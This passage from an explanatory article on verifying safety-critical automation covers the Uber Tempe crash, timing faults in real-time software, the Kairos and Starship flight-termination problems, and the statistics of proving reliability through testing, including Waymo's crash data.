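The order of selection affects the result. If two triggers detect the same failures equally early, whichever is selected first gets all the credit and the other appears to add nothing. NASA didn't select triggers step by step for the Space Launch System because the process was complicated and the schedule was tight. Instead, it evaluated whole sets of triggers and credited each rescue to the trigger that would fire first. This method is sound for valuing a set, but it can overstate the value of an individual trigger.

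Lo and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities of failure, the warning times and the effects of an explosion are all uncertain, some very uncertain, and that they rest on engineers' judgements. The method is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many crews would survive.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

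The car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when there was still plenty of time to stop, but the car had difficulty identifying her and predicting her path.

| Time before impact | Speed | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
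| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
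| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it usually expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. The woman was walking across the lanes, and her successive positions showed that she was heading towards the car's path, but the software ignored the earlier ones each time it reclassified her. A persistence count that returns to zero after one normal reading has the same weakness, because it discards the abnormal readings that came before.

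The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not assign even pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it had continuously tracked the person as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's operators had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block, and their training covered such crossings.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer to the right around what it had classified as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible. Uber's software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it suppressed its planned braking for one second, which Uber said was meant to stop false alarms from causing needless extreme manoeuvres. The software used the second to check the hazard and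 look for another path. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the car gave her no sound or light when the second began.

When that second ended, impact was 0.2 seconds away. The design allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a video. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was going about 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

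Removing the one-second suppression of braking, which attracted the most attention, would probably not have prevented the collision by itself. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², longer than the time left before impact. A rough calculation suggests that without the suppression, the car would still have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second. With that limit and no suppression, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. Both restrictions softened the car's reaction to false alarms but also weakened its response to a real emergency.

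The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining the suppression with a design that ruled out hard braking when a crash could be softened but not avoided. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. Contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had accepted missed emergencies in exchange for fewer false alarms because it assumed the operator would catch those emergencies, but it had done too little to make sure operators were watching.

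Uber had also given up an independent detector, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said that the radars could interfere with each other and that the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 variations, the car would have slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 16 km/h.

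Those results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo's pedestrian detection was also designed for speeds up to 69 km/h, and the car was going slightly faster than that. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. This test makes it much more credible that the disabled system would have helped.

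### What is known about unneeded braking

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once in 1,000 hours of driving and its detector gives a false alarm once in ten hours. Only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. If the car brakes hard for every alarm, drivers behind it will have to react to about a hundred unnecessary emergency stops for each necessary one.

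Sudden braking can cause rear-end collisions, the most common kind of crash in Uber's records. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The list doesn't give the cause of each collision, so we can't tell how many followed a needless stop. Some may have happened because the test cars drove more cautiously than other drivers expected.

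The best evidence from the case is what happened after Uber removed the suppression. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars could brake immediately in an emergency and brake hard even if this would only reduce the force of a crash. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, after moving Uber's own radars to another frequency, and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber told the NTSB that hard braking for falsely detected emergencies had not increased.

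If so, Uber had found a way to respond faster without causing more false alarms, probably because the detector had improved. Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is plausible, but Uber was testing the software on the same crash that had prompted the changes.

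The report of no extra false alarms also comes from Uber, and as of August 2019 it covered a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from that speed, but needs about 28 metres from 71 km/h, the speed of the Tempe car. At the higher speed, the car therefore has to start braking when the object is about three times as far away and its sensors have had less chance to identify it.

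## Why is correct timing hard to verify?

A correct response still fails if it comes too late. In the earlier braking example, an extra 100 milliseconds was enough for the car to hit the lorry. A system can also respond too soon, before a part that has only paused can recover. Space One, a Japanese launch company, probably lost a rocket this way in March 2026.

Engineers therefore have to check when each output appears as well as what it contains. Checking the timing is hard because the same program can take a different amount of time on each run, even when its input and output are the same.

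### The longest time a program can take

The worst-case execution time of a piece of code is the longest it can take on a given processor, whatever the input and whatever the processor was doing beforehand. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, argue that this maximum must exist, since the code has a finite number of possible inputs and the hardware is deterministic at the basic level. But engineers don't usually know what it is, and may have no way of finding out. They can estimate it by timing the code in tests, or by static analysis, which calculates a limit from a model of the code and the processor. The two methods err in opposite directions:

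longest time seen in tests ≤ true worst case < estimate from static analysis

Engineers who rely on tests usually add a safety margin, or use statistics to extrapolate from the slowest runs. Their estimate of the longest running time can still be too low if the tests never produced the slowest conditions. Static analysis can also give a wrong estimate, for example if the processor's manual lists the wrong delay for an instruction. Even when the analysis is sound, its estimate for a modern processor can be far longer than any time seen in tests.

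Much of this gap comes from the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a program reads 100,000 values, and each takes 1 nanosecond to fetch from the cache or 100 nanoseconds from main memory. If 98% of the values are in the cache, the reads take about 0.3 milliseconds. If none are, they take 10 milliseconds. Engineers who can't show by analysis which values will be in the cache have to assume 10 milliseconds, although the program may never take close to that long. They can then either buy a much faster processor than the car seems to need or rely on the tests.

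Programs running on different cores of a modern chip can delay each other because one core may have to wait while another uses the main memory. A perception program that always finishes in 40 milliseconds when it runs alone may take longer when a mapping program runs beside it. To calculate an upper limit on the program's running time, engineers need to know how every program on the chip uses memory, including programs from other suppliers.

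Graphics processors, which run many neural networks, make timing even harder to verify. A new job may have to wait for an earlier one to finish, and the manufacturer may not publish the rules that decide which job runs next. The network often does a fixed amount of arithmetic per image, but the software that tracks the detected objects has more to do when there are more of them. This software can therefore be slowest on a crowded street, where a delay is most dangerous.

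### Why the average is not enough

The table shows invented processing times for 1,000 camera frames in a perception system that receives ten frames a second and must finish each one within 100 milliseconds.

| Processing time | Number of frames | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 900 | 1.5 m |
| 80 ms | 90 | 2.4 m |
| 150 ms | 9 | 4.5 m |
| 400 ms | 1 | 12 m |

Ten frames in every 1,000 miss the deadline, or one every ten seconds, even though the average of 54 milliseconds is well under it and 99% of frames take 80 milliseconds or less. These slow frames form the distribution's tail. The 400-millisecond frame occurs about 36 times an hour but adds only 0.4 milliseconds to the average.

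One slow frame can also delay the frames behind it. If the software handles every frame in order and the next few need 50 milliseconds each, the frame after the 400-millisecond one is ready 350 milliseconds after the camera took it, and the four after that are late too. Developers can avoid the queue by discarding old frames and processing the newest, but the car then loses several observations of any moving object.

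A longer test will catch more of the rare long delays, but not necessarily the ones that matter for fault response. When a sensor breaks, the software may have to record the error, send warnings and calculate a fallback path while still driving the car. The computer may therefore be busiest when it has to respond fastest, and hours of timing data from a healthy car won't include that load.

### Sharing a processor

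Several tasks usually share a processor, and a scheduler decides which one runs next. Suppose a steering task must run every 10 milliseconds and takes 4, a fault check must run every 20 and takes 3, and a logging task must run every 100 and takes 8. Together they use 63% of the processor's time, leaving 37% unused.

Now suppose that a task, once started, always runs to the end. On the test bench, steering runs first, then the fault check, and logging starts at 7 milliseconds. The next steering task is due to start at 10 milliseconds but must wait until logging ends at 15. It finishes at 19, one millisecond before its deadline, so the test passes. In the car, a fault message starts logging 2.5 milliseconds later than on the bench. Steering then finishes at 21.5 milliseconds, 1.5 milliseconds late. Repeating the bench test wouldn't reveal the problem, because logging would start at the same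 moment each time.

The usual remedy is preemption, which lets an urgent task interrupt a less urgent one. In this example, it would let steering start on time. But it also lets one task interrupt another at almost any point, which creates many more situations to test. Burns and Littlewood write that engineers therefore time the individual components and then calculate whether the whole system will meet its deadlines. This calculation works only if there is a limit on how often outside events can interrupt the processor. A broken sensor that sends a flood of error messages could exceed that limit.

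Small variations in timing, known as jitter, can also make a result wrong without making it late. Suppose a car's software assumes its distance measurements are 20 milliseconds apart. If the gap to the lorry ahead shrinks by 0.6 metres between two measurements, the software calculates a closing speed of 30 m/s. If the measurements were really 30 milliseconds apart, the true speed is 20 m/s, so the result is wrong even though the distances and the arithmetic are correct. Recording the exact time of each measurement solves this problem, as long as all the clocks agree.

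### Watchdogs and resets

A watchdog timer is a countdown that restarts a computer if its software freezes. Working software resets the countdown at regular intervals. If the countdown reaches zero, the hardware forces a restart.

The length of the countdown is a compromise, like the persistence period of a fault detector. If a healthy program sometimes needs 40 milliseconds between signals, a 30-millisecond watchdog will restart a working computer. A 100-millisecond watchdog avoids this but takes longer to detect a real freeze. If the restart then takes 200 milliseconds, the function is unavailable for up to 300 milliseconds. On the tightest bend that Kaihara and colleagues studied, the car had only 240 milliseconds to restore its steering. A restart would take too long, so the car would need a spare controller that was already running.

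A reset also interrupts the data sent to the equipment around the computer, and each unit has to determine whether the computer has failed permanently or will resume sending shortly.

### The third Kairos launch

Kairos is an 18-metre rocket that Space One built to launch small satellites. According to Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, it is the first Japanese rocket with an autonomous flight termination system. In each of the system's two channels, a control unit in the third stage sends commands to a termination unit in each of the three stages, and those units set off the explosives.

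Space One's vice president, Nobuhiro Sekino, told reporters on launch day that a fault in either channel makes the other end the flight at once, Mynavi News reported. If the working channel simply took over, as an ordinary spare computer would, the rocket would be a single fault away from being impossible to stop. The rule protects people on the ground, but it also means that a second channel gives the rocket a second way to destroy itself needlessly. If each channel had a 1% chance of a brief interruption during a flight, about 2% of flights would end for that reason alone.

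Space One's account of 30 August 2026 gives this probable sequence for the third launch:

1. Static electricity built up on the rocket, apparently before launch and through its connections to ground equipment.
2. The rocket took off on 5 March 2026 and flew as planned.
3. Electrical noise from the static entered a communication line in one channel, between the control unit and the first-stage termination unit.
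4. The communication software reset, which cut the link for a short time.
5. Before the link came back, the safety system decided that it might lose the ability to end the flight and sent the termination command.
6. The rocket destroyed itself 68.8 seconds after liftoff, at an altitude of about 29 kilometres and roughly halfway through the planned first-stage flight.

The reset was something the designers had expected and provided for. Sekino said that there was a slight mismatch between the time the link needed to recover and the time at which the system made its decision, and that Space One had not fully tested this. For the design to work, three times have to be in the right order:

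time for the link to recover < wait before termination < time the rocket can safely fly on one channel

On Space One's third flight, the system did not wait long enough for the recovery to finish. The company has not said how much longer the recovery took, but tests can miss this kind of fault when some resets finish within the wait and others don't. Suppose resets take between 150 and 250 milliseconds, with every duration equally likely, and the system waits 200 milliseconds. Half of all resets would end the flight, so a single test would have a 50% chance of missing the problem.

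An earlier flight had not exposed the problem either. The second Kairos, launched in December 2024, had an identical safety system and flew well past 68.8 seconds before a different fault ended the flight. That flight provides evidence about reset timing only if a reset occurred during it.

sorae's *スペースワンが「カイロス」3号機の飛行中断について原因究明結果を報告* (2026) describes an investigation that included outside experts. When the investigators applied static electricity to the communication path, the termination unit's communications sometimes reset and the link dropped. Static can therefore cause the fault, but Space One says only that it probably did so in flight. Sekino admitted that the company had paid too little attention to static in the parts that connect to ground equipment, because the rocket no longer uses them after liftoff.

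There is less doubt that the rocket itself was working properly. Sekino said the flight and onboard equipment showed no significant abnormalities before the rocket destroyed itself, according to a Reuters report published by GMA News, *Space One's third rocket failure leaves Japan without commercial launch capability*. The report described the trajectory in the live footage as wobbly, but Space One found that the rocket had stayed on its planned course.

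Space One plans to remove static from the rocket more thoroughly, make the equipment more resistant to electrical noise, and change the reset software so that a reset caused by noise no longer ends the flight. The first two changes should make resets rarer. Only the software change addresses the timing mismatch, and it would also help if something other than static caused a later reset.

The remaining channel is unlikely to fail by coincidence during a longer wait. If it failed once in 1,000 hours on average, the chance of its failing during a one-second wait would be about one in 3.6 million. But static that resets one channel might reset the other in the same second, and then nothing on board could stop the rocket if it went off course. The new software therefore has to tolerate a short silence without ignoring a dead link. The fixes have not yet flown, and Space One's *カイロスロケット 4 号機の打上げ予定について*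 (2026) sets the fourth launch for 22 January 2027.

### Patience would not have saved the first Kairos

The first Kairos rocket flew for about five seconds in March 2024. Jiji Press' *カイロス2号機、12月打ち上げ 民間ロケット、失敗原因特定* (2024) reports that Space One had overestimated how fast the solid fuel would burn, so the first stage produced less thrust and the rocket flew more slowly than predicted. The safety system, which Space One had given strict limits, treated the low speed as a fault and ended the flight.

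A slightly longer wait would probably have saved the third rocket, because the link was about to recover, but it wouldn't have saved the first, because the low thrust was real and wouldn't have corrected itself in a few milliseconds. The mistake on the first flight was in the predicted speed and the limits around it. Mynavi News suggests that a person might have let that rocket continue and that it might have succeeded, though nobody can check this. Space One revised the limits before the second flight, according to Jiji Press' *カイロス打ち上げ、また失敗 民間ロケット、飛行中断* (2024).

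### Starship broke up too late

SpaceX had the opposite problem on the first flight of Starship, its largest rocket, in April 2023. Jonathan O'Callaghan writes in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the rocket lost control and began to tumble. SpaceX said that the onboard safety system automatically issued a destruct command and that all the detonators fired as expected. But the rocket kept tumbling in one piece for about 40 seconds before it broke up.

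Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that a human operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to end a flight, while an autonomous system takes milliseconds. On Starship, the delay after the command was about ten times as long as the few seconds automation saves. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the explosives took far too long to rupture the tanks and that the system needed a much longer detonating cord. He also thought that the thicker air lower down had probably helped break up the rocket, so even the late breakup may not have been due to the explosives alone.

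The wreckage fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody. If the rocket had gone off course soon after launch, it could have reached people within 40 seconds. This system would have passed a test that measured only the time until the detonators fired. The time that matters runs until the rocket breaks apart, and measuring it requires testing the explosives on a realistic tank because software tests can't measure it.

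### More possible orders than anyone can test

The third Kairos was lost to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Such faults can stay hidden for years if the harmful order is rare. In 1981, NASA called off the first attempt to launch the Space Shuttle because the backup computer could not synchronise with the primary computers. The fault depended on exactly when the computers started up, and most start-ups went normally, so most tests did not reveal it.

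Testing every possible order is out of the question for all but the smallest programs. Suppose two programs run side by side, one with m steps and the other with n. Each keeps its own steps in sequence, but the steps of one can fall anywhere between those of the other. The number of possible orders is:

(m + n)! / (m! × n!)

The exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Two programs with two steps each can run in 6 orders. With ten steps each, they can run in 184,756 orders, which would take about two days to test at one per second. With 20 steps each, there are about 138 billion orders, which would take more than 4,000 years to test at the same rate. Three programs with ten steps each can run in about 5.6 trillion orders.

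Most of these orders give the same result, so engineers don't need to test them all, but they do need to know which ones matter. For Kairos, the order of only two events mattered, the recovery of the link and the decision to terminate. Someone could have found the mismatch by comparing the longest recovery time with the shortest wait, but it was hard to think of doing so.

Another approach is to design software so that its tasks can run in fewer possible orders. Burns and Littlewood propose a system with two channels on separate hardware. Channel A performs every function. Its tasks start when events occur and can preempt one another, which uses the processor efficiently. Engineers estimate its reliability from measurements. Channel B performs only the critical functions. Its tasks start at fixed times and can't interrupt each other at arbitrary points. This wastes some processor capacity,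 but makes the channel simple enough for static analysis to support a claim that it will never miss a deadline. The system fails only if both channels miss the same deadline.

The claim about channel B might be wrong, so Burns and Littlewood give it a probability. The failure rate of the whole system is then at most:

(rate at which A misses deadlines) × (probability that B is imperfect)

If A misses one deadline per 1,000 hours and there is a one in 1,000 chance that B is imperfect, the failure rate is at most one per million hours. Multiplying the two numbers is safe because the formula already assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B misses every deadline A misses. Common-cause failures would make this multiplication invalid for two ordinary channels.

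The method's weak point is the one in 1,000, which is an expert's judgement about whether the analysis of B contains a mistake. The method also assumes the deadlines are correct. If a deadline is too long for stable flight, both channels can meet it and the vehicle can still crash. The method would not have caught the fault on Kairos either, because the software could send its termination command on schedule but before the link had time to recover.

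## How much testing would show that the system is safe enough?

In the two-channel example, the complex channel missed one deadline per 1,000 hours. Engineers could check a rate like that by running the channel for a few months. Requirements for life-critical software are often far stricter. For example, the target for aircraft flight-control software is one failure in a billion flight hours, and nobody can run a test that long.

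### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, engineers look for the n at which a system as bad as p would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Showing a reliability of 0.999 (p = 0.001) takes 2,995 trials without a failure. By the same rule, showing that the failure rate in continuous running is below r takes about 3/r hours or miles without a failure.

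A system exactly at the limit would pass such a test one time in 20, so a clean run isn't proof. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Failures during the test also increase the amount of testing required. At 95% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two.

Showing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours therefore takes 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000. Such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies.

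Simulation can run faster than real time, but somebody still has to check every output, and the simulated inputs have to resemble real ones. At ten inputs a second, the software in this example must fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion.

### Road deaths

US drivers kill so few people per mile that it is hard to show that a self-driving car kills fewer. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure rule to calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

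Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. The second row of the table gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

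If the cars were only 5% better at avoiding deaths, demonstrating it would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving their cars before releasing them to the public.

The argument is sound, but the largest mileage figures depend on the cars being only slightly safer than human drivers. A fleet with a true death rate 95% below the human rate would have an 86% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, so it would not need billions of miles of testing.

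### Rockets, and faults that rarely happen

Rockets fly far too rarely for the rule to give a useful answer. The table shows the highest failure probability consistent with a run of successful flights at 95% confidence.

| Successful flights in a row | Failure probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A rocket that flew every week would need more than 57 years to complete the number of flights in the last row. Engineers would also have to assume that every flight used the same design in similar conditions.

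Fault responses are used even less often than the vehicle. Suppose one launch in 100 has the failure that an abort trigger is meant to detect. Showing from flights alone that the trigger works 99.9% of the time would take 2,995 such failures, or about 300,000 launches. Limits on false aborts are also hard to confirm from flights. Melcher and colleagues calculated a limit of one false abort in about 1.8 million flights, which would take 5.4 million flights to confirm.

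When a system rarely has to respond, engineers can test it by creating the demands for a response themselves. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the example of the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Like an abort trigger, this software must act only when something goes wrong. To show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below one in 1,000, engineers need about 4,600 demands without a failure. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they need about 46,000, and they ran a test of that size on the Sizewell software.

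But the artificial demands have to occur in the same proportions as the real ones. The tests available for the Sizewell B assessment were intensive but not representative, so the experts could not turn the results directly into a failure probability. They agreed to claim a probability of one in 1,000 instead of the original target of one in 10,000. To write representative tests for a rocket, engineers would need to know how a failing engine behaves in its last second, including in kinds of failure that have not happened yet.

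### A new version starts again

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but points out that they assume the car and its pattern of driving don't change. Neither assumption is realistic for a company that keeps improving its software and moving into new cities.

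Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free running since then. There is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, even if it changes only one line, and the earlier record contains no information about the effect of the fix.

Suppose a fleet drives 270 million miles without a death but releases new software every 10 million miles. By Littlewood's standard, only 10 million of those miles count as evidence for the latest release. Under the rule, its death rate could still be as high as 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. The earlier miles probably count for something, since the versions have much in common, but it is hard to decide how much. An engineer can trace which functions are affected by a change to conventional code, but retraining a neural network can change all of its weights, so there may be no unchanged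 part to which the old evidence still applies.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior belief about how reliable the system is. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini used a simple version to show how little a clean record supports by itself. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is:

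t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To have a 95% chance of surviving that long, it needs 19,000 failure-free hours. To have only a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, it needs 10 billion failure-free hours, which is also the mean time to failure in Butler and Finelli's example.

Engineers usually have evidence from outside the test, such as code reviews and experience building similar systems. But when the target failure rate is extremely low, the conclusion has to depend almost entirely on their prior belief. Suppose an engineer considers those reviews and past projects to be worth 3 billion failure-free hours. A year of continuous testing adds 8,760 hours, or about 0.0003%, so the engineer would reach practically the same conclusion without the test.

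Littlewood and other researchers later worked on more conservative methods, which start from one limited belief and assume the worst about the rest. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that an abort trigger misses no more than one emergency in 100,000, but has no idea how often it misses if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, it would then never work, so the overall chance of a miss would be about one in 100. But a single successful test rules out a trigger that never works. After 1,000 successful demands, the highest chance of a miss consistent with the engineer's belief is about one in 73,000. Someone who started with no belief either way would need about 73,000 successful demands to reach the same figure.

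This is the most useful way around the rule, because a test of practical size makes a large difference. But the result depends on the engineer's 99% confidence being justified. If the engineer should have been only 90% sure, the worst case after the same test is about one in 20,000. Littlewood notes that engineers judged the safety of recent airliners well before they entered service, while equally competent engineers misjudged Ariane 5, a European rocket lost on its first flight.

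### Extrapolating from past repairs

Reliability growth models use the history of debugging. Each time a program fails, programmers fix the fault and record how long the next failure takes to appear. If the times between failures grow steadily, a curve fitted to them can predict how reliable the program is after the latest fix.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. One of them failed on 98% of inputs in the first recorded version and on 0.08% five versions later. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last such fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

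Testing improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause frequent failures usually appear first. In the testing of one command and control system that Littlewood describes, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 1,054 seconds after 130. That estimate had grown less than fourfold, while the total test time had grown nearly twelvefold. Finding the remaining faults can take far longer. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

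Reliability growth models are helpful for software with modest targets. For safety-critical software, even when the target is achievable, a smooth curve through earlier repairs still can't rule out a mistake in the latest one.

### Independently written programs

Computers that run the same program have the same bugs. One possible remedy is to have three teams each write a separate program from the same specification and let the computers vote.

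If the programs fail independently, ordinary testing could show that the system meets an extreme reliability target. Suppose each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, a rate high enough to measure. Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of at least two failing together during an hour is then about one in 90 million. Without independence, the same measurements are consistent with a chance anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

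John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that failures are independent in an experiment published in 1986. They ran 27 versions of a program on one million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two versions would have failed on the same input no more than about 170 times across all 351 pairs. The actual number was much greater, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

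Versions can fail together because programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Littlewood describes a less obvious reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version independently has a 7% chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.07%, as in the experiment. Two versions would then fail together on about 49 inputs in a million, 100 times as many as if all inputs had the average failure rate.

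The shared failures in this example are still 14 times rarer than the failures of a single version, so having two versions is worthwhile. Experiments have also found some benefit from multiple versions. But engineers can't assume the size of the benefit or easily measure it. If two programs share a failure once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see it. Researchers have disputed how much can be concluded from the Knight and Leveson experiment, but those who rely on independence still have to show that their own programs fail independently.

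### Testing every input

A very small program can be tested on every possible input, which removes the need for statistics, at least about whether its outputs match its requirements. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran and checked 320 cases a second on each processor core. He estimates that 32 cores could, within a day, test all of the about 134 million input combinations for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags.

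This might suit a simple safety monitor, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Four pressure readings of 12 bits each have about 280 trillion combinations, which would take nearly 900 years at the same speed. Ashmore suggests testing only the inputs that should trigger a safe shutdown, if there are few enough of them. False alarms would then need separate evidence, as would the requirements themselves and the timing faults described earlier.

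### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock published their calculation, Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board, almost the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, using police crash records and estimates of miles driven. It excludes freeways from the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The crash counts in the table are approximate and derived from Waymo's published differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

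| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance can't explain reductions this large, but an unfair comparison might. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. But it counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming this, so its count may be missing some cases. Three more would lower the reduction in serious injuries from 95% to about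 90%.

The human drivers include people who are drunk or tired, and people in old cars. Comparing Waymo with this group can show whether its service makes the roads safer than they are now, but not whether its cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo acknowledges that there is no reliable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. The effect of vehicle age is easier to check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars with modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles account for little of the difference.

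The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four cities, but a higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results could be right, since they cover different periods and the institute also counted crashes without injuries. Benzinga calls the study independent, although Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of safety research partners.

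The reduction has also held up as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Waymo's researchers had found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, close to today's 82%. This is some reassurance that software changes along the way have not undone the benefit, but it doesn't guarantee the same for the next release. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

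This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's doubt that test driving could provide the evidence before release, because Waymo gathered most of its miles while carrying paying passengers. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether a software version is ready.

### Which outcomes the mileage can settle

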